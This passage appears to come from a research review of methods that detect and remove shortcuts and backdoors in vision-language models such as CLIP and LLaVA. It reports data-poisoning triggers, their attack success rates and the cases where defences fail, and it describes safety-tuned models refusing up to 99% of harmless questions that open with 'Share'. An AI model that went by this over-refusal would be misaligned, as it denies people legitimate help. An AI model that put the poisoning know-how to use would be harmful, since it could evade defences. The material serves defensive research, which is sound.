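Here $\theta_0$ is the model before unlearning. Unlike gradient ascent, NPO pushes more weakly as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. But with PURGE's setting of $\beta=0.1$, the push is still at 77% of its initial strength when the answer's probability has fallen to 1% of its original value.

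The table shows percentages before and after unlearning with PURGE-M and NPO.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over four combinations of object and cue | 54.4 → 77.5 | 62.7 → 82.9 |
| Accuracy on the worst combination | 32.0 → 60.1 | 46.3 → 62.8 |
| Accuracy on POPE, random split | 67.2 → 98.1 | 79.1 → 99.6 |
| Captions that mention an absent object | 41.2 → 11.3 | 32.4 → 9.6 |

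These comparisons are with the original models, not with models fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the same images. POPE uses the same question as PURGE's training ("Is there a boat in the image?"), so training on that question may explain part of the improvement.

On Waterbirds, PURGE-M raised CLIP's accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 44.9% to 79.6%, while average accuracy stayed at about 91%. Ordinary fine-tuning on images from the same dataset reached 77.1% on the worst combination but lowered the average to 81.3%. Compared with fine-tuning, unlearning therefore helped mainly by preserving average accuracy. Waterbirds also comes with background labels, so the shortcut was known in advance.

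In pictures with the background or cue but no object, the original model reported the object 56% to 65% of the time, and the three versions did so 12% to 23% of the time after unlearning. PURGE-D did best even on pictures chosen by PURGE-M's method (14.9% against 19.8%), perhaps because it trains explicitly on "no" answers. But on another set of cue-only pictures, taken from the training photographs, models repaired with PURGE-M were still wrong 37% to 42% of the time.

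The paper lists highly entangled object and background cues as a weakness. PURGE-M excludes training pictures that contain both a boat and water, although most boats are on water. PURGE also depends on its editing tools. After PURGE-H painted the object out of pictures, an independent detector still found it in about 20% of the edited copies.

### Words that go with refusal

In *Safety Mirage*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found a shortcut by counting words in VLGuard, a dataset for teaching vision-language models to refuse harmful requests. Among its training questions, only harmful requests opened with "share", so the word predicted refusal even though it is no reason to refuse.

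The researchers then put "Share" at the start of harmless questions. The table shows the percentage of these questions that versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B refused to answer. SPA-VL is a separate safety dataset.

| Model | VLGuard, original question | VLGuard, with "Share" | SPA-VL, original question | SPA-VL, with "Share" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.36 | 0.36 | 14.72 | 9.81 |
| Fine-tuned on refusals | 4.48 | 91.76 | 68.68 | 98.87 |
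| Unlearning with NPO | 2.51 | 11.69 | 16.60 | 17.36 |
| Unlearning with RMU | 1.25 | 7.56 | 18.11 | 19.24 |

RMU pushes the model's internal vectors for harmful inputs towards a random direction. Both unlearning methods start from the model before safety training and don't use the refusals as training answers. They therefore avoid teaching the shortcut, but the experiment doesn't show that they can remove it from a model that already has it. They lowered accuracy on ordinary questions about images by about 1 percentage point.

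The refusal rate after RMU is low partly because the model rarely refused anything. It refused only 5% of VLGuard's harmful requests and gave irrelevant answers to 94%. The NPO model still refused 51% of those requests, so it is better evidence that a model can refuse harmful requests without relying on "share".

Word counts show only that the cue was available in the training data. To check whether the fine-tuned model used it, Chen and colleagues replaced one word at a time with padding and measured the probability of a refusal. Masking "Share" lowered that probability significantly. The drop is a leave-one-out score, but they used it to test a word they already suspected.

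### Finding the training examples

Huang et al. look for poisoned training pairs. Their detector requires the training data, but not knowledge of the trigger, the target or the number of poisoned pairs. They train CLIP on all the data, including any poisoned pairs, and compute a vector for each image.

The trigger makes the vectors of poisoned images similar to one another and different from the rest. If one pair in 10,000 is poisoned, a poisoned image in a random batch of 1,024 has about a 90% chance of being the only one. Its nearest neighbours are then clean images, which are far away from it but close to one another. One of the outlier scores the researchers tested, SLOF, measures this:

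$$\mathrm{SLOF}_k(q)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in \mathrm{NN}_k(q)}\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}$$

The set $\mathrm{NN}_k(q)$ contains the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $q$, and $d_k$ is the distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. If that distance is 30 for a poisoned image and 15 for each of its neighbours, the score is $30/15 = 2$. An image in a region where images are evenly spaced scores about 1.

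With a ResNet-50 encoder and the patch trigger, a random poisoned pair outscored a random clean one 99.9% of the time. The figure was 97.1% when the attacker left the captions unchanged. With ViT-B/16 and unchanged captions, it fell to 71.5%, but that attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

Huang et al. then removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores on a related measure and retrained CLIP from scratch. The patch attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, and clean accuracy fell from 17.0% to 16.2%. Some other attacks partly survived, including one that combined three triggers with different targets and still had a 15.0% success rate. Scoring the pairs takes about 15 minutes on four GPUs, but each training run takes about 100 GPU hours, so the method suits a developer who hasn't yet trained the final model.

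The detector flagged 798 similar images in web data that nobody had deliberately poisoned, all with the same caption about a birthday cake with number-shaped candles. To check whether these images had created an accidental backdoor, the researchers searched for an image pattern that would make CLIP choose this caption. When they added the pattern to ImageNet photographs, their own model chose the caption 92.4% of the time and a public OpenCLIP model chose it 98.9% of the time. Such searches can sometimes find a working pattern in a clean model too, so repeating the search for ordinary captions would be a useful control.

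Outlier detection is less promising for common natural shortcuts. If thousands of training pictures show waterbirds over water, each has many close neighbours and is unlikely to stand out as an outlier. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) instead trace a prediction to specific regions of individual training images. They report that this reveals patch shortcuts that ordinary attribution methods miss.

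### Subtracting the backdoor from the weights

Abdelraheem and colleagues remove backdoors by changing the weights directly. Their method, TBAR, first fine-tunes the backdoored model $\theta_b$ on triggered examples alone, which gives $\theta_{b+t}$. It then moves the weights the opposite way:

$$\hat\tau=\theta_{b+t}-\theta_b,\qquad \hat\theta=\theta_b-\alpha\hat\tau$$

If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.30 to 0.34 and $\alpha$ is 2, the repaired model's weight is 0.22. UBT also strengthens the backdoor before removing it, but only to select training pairs.

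The table compares defences for CLIP ViT-B/32, with clean accuracy first and attack success rate second, both in percent. WaNet's trigger slightly warps the whole image.

| Defence | BadNet | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.69 / 84.48 | 61.39 / 99.67 | 61.32 / 93.12 |
| CleanCLIP | 51.41 / 4.11 | 51.02 / 0.05 | 51.09 / 0.04 |
| Gradient ascent, known trigger | 59.89 / 7.95 | 59.92 / 0.01 | 58.71 / 0.04 |
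| TBAR, known trigger | 59.28 / 0.38 | 60.46 / 0.09 | 60.14 / 0.05 |
| Gradient ascent, reconstructed trigger | 60.41 / 8.30 | 56.92 / 76.40 | 60.22 / 35.67 |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | 60.29 / 0.33 | 55.56 / 0.90 | 56.85 / 0.64 |

When the trigger was known, TBAR needed 1,500 triggered examples, while CleanCLIP used 100,000 clean ones. Gradient ascent did nearly as well as TBAR, but it was much more sensitive to when training stopped. One or two passes through the data could match TBAR, but further training often sharply reduced clean accuracy.

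If the trigger is unknown, TBAR uses DECREE, a tool that searches for a small pattern that makes the vectors of different images alike. The researchers add this pattern to images and take the ImageNet class the model predicts as the presumed target. The reconstructed pattern doesn't have to match the real trigger. A small pattern was enough to remove even the Blended backdoor, whose trigger covers the whole image, although clean accuracy fell by almost 6 points. The real trigger kept losing strength after the reconstructed one had stopped working, so TBAR continues subtracting for about ten more steps unless clean accuracy falls too far.

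Removing a backdoor is less reliable with a reconstructed trigger than with the known one. On the larger ViT-L/14, BadNet's success rate was 15.28% after removal with the reconstructed trigger, compared with 0.14% with the known trigger. DECREE also fails to detect BadCLIP, an attack that uses a patch optimised for CLIP, so TBAR could remove that backdoor only when the researchers supplied the trigger.

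A direction learned from one model can also repair another. Abdelraheem and colleagues subtracted the direction for a patch trigger, learned from an ImageNet model, from a model trained on SUN397, a scene dataset. The second model had the same trigger but a different target, and the attack success rate still fell from 91.20% to 0.99%. This suggests that subtracting the direction weakens the model's response to the patch, not just the patch's link to one target.

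### What each method needs in advance

| Method | Data and access | Knowledge or assumption about the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| PURGE-M | Labelled images, a detector and a trainable model | A language model can name the cue, and the detector can find it |
| Word counts | Training questions and answers | Individual words carry the shortcut |
| Outlier detection | The whole training set | Few examples teach the shortcut |
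| TBAR, known trigger | Model weights and triggered images | The trigger and its target |
| TBAR, reconstructed trigger | Model weights and clean images | A small pattern can stand in for the trigger, and the target is on a list of classes |
| Token scores | An input and, for gradient methods, access to the model | Which output to explain |

Token scores require the least knowledge of the cue, but they also provide the least direct evidence of a shortcut. A token can score highly because it is a valid reason for the answer.

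### Testing a cue directly

A counterfactual test changes only the suspected cue and checks whether the model's answer changes. It tests whether the model relies on the cue, whereas word counts test only whether the cue predicts the answer in the data.

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, show how much these can differ in text classifiers. In MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. UNMASK asks a language model to propose such patterns as rules that a computer can check, and keeps those that predict a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the meaning. If $x_j$ is an example and $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ its rewritten version, the effect on the suspected label $y$ is

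$$\Delta p_j=p_\theta(y\mid x_j^{\text{cf}})-p_\theta(y\mid x_j)$$

A clearly negative average means the model relied on the pattern. This test confirmed nine of ten patterns for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same examples. For sentiment classification, it confirmed none, and training the models to ignore the suspected patterns didn't help.

Counterfactual tests can mislead too. UNMASK often removes several patterns from an example at once, so the effect can't always be attributed to one of them. Edited pictures may contain traces of the removed object or look unnatural. Like leave-one-out scores, these tests can miss a cue when another cue is enough to produce the answer.

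The larger limitation is that someone has to suggest the cue. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automate this step with an AI agent that proposes visual attributes, runs experiments and revises its hypotheses. They used it to find attributes that CLIP's image encoder relies on. But an agent can test only the cues it proposes, which may not include a faint overlay or an odd patch.

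### Using scores to propose a cue

Token scores can supply the missing hypothesis, but it still needs a separate test. *DBR* (2025) skips that test and treats the words with the highest integrated gradients scores as the shortcut. In a film review, these words could include "good", which is a valid reason for a positive label.

*Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) uses attention scores to pick important words, such as "good" and "Spielberg", then checks them by comparing datasets and altering the text to separate valid reasons from shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that comparing datasets works only if at least one of them doesn't contain the shortcut.

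The closest example for CLIP is CLIPGuard, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) describe in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*. It masks one grid cell of an image at a time and measures how far the image vector moves. Within the cells above a threshold, it outlines separate regions, paints over each one and computes

$$\text{Score}(s)=\alpha\,\Delta e_s+\beta\,\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$$

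where $\Delta e_s$ is the change in the image vector after painting over region $s$, and $\Delta\mathrm{Sim}_s$ is the average fall in similarity to the captions that originally matched best. CLIPGuard keeps the painted version of any region that scores above a second threshold.

On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, CLIPGuard reduced BadNet's success rate from 93.18% to 4.13%, while clean accuracy fell from 61.56% to 57.28%. The first step mainly saved time. In a test with misleading words printed on the images, using the map to narrow the search took 0.95 seconds per image, compared with 8.04 seconds for checking regions across the whole picture. The attack's success rate was 3.14% with the map and 5.09% without it.

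CLIPGuard's second step confirms that the selected region influences the image vector, but not that the region is a shortcut. Painting over the dog in an ordinary dog photograph would also move the image vector and lower its similarity with "dog". Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report accuracy and attack success, but not how often the selected region matches the trigger. CLIPGuard cleans only the input, so the backdoor stays in the model.

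CLEAR, a similar method for medical models described in *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), checks each phrase of an answer separately. A grounding model proposes the image region that belongs to a phrase, and CLEAR tests whether the phrase depends on that region by altering it and asking the question again. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) takes the same approach inside an image classifier. Switching off a suspicious internal feature, found from a single image, reduced the classifier's reliance on the shortcut with little loss of accuracy.

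None of these methods uses token scores to find a cue, confirms it, and then unlearns it in a vision-language model, but the steps already exist. For Waterbirds, researchers could score image patches for the difference between "waterbird" and "landbird" and check whether water often ranks highly. They could then replace the water with land behind some birds and add water behind others, leaving the birds unchanged. As a control, they could make equally large edits that don't change the type of background. If only the swaps between land and water regularly changed the answer, they could use water as the cue in PURGE-M and repeat the edits after unlearning.

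The scores would also reduce the number of tests. Removing each of 49 patches in turn from 1,000 images takes 49,000 runs of the model, while testing only the top three takes 3,000, plus the computation needed for the scores. But the true cue may not be among the top three, especially if it is diffuse, like the blurred background in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments. Researchers could run the same counterfactual test on cues suggested by word counts, outlying training pairs or a language model.
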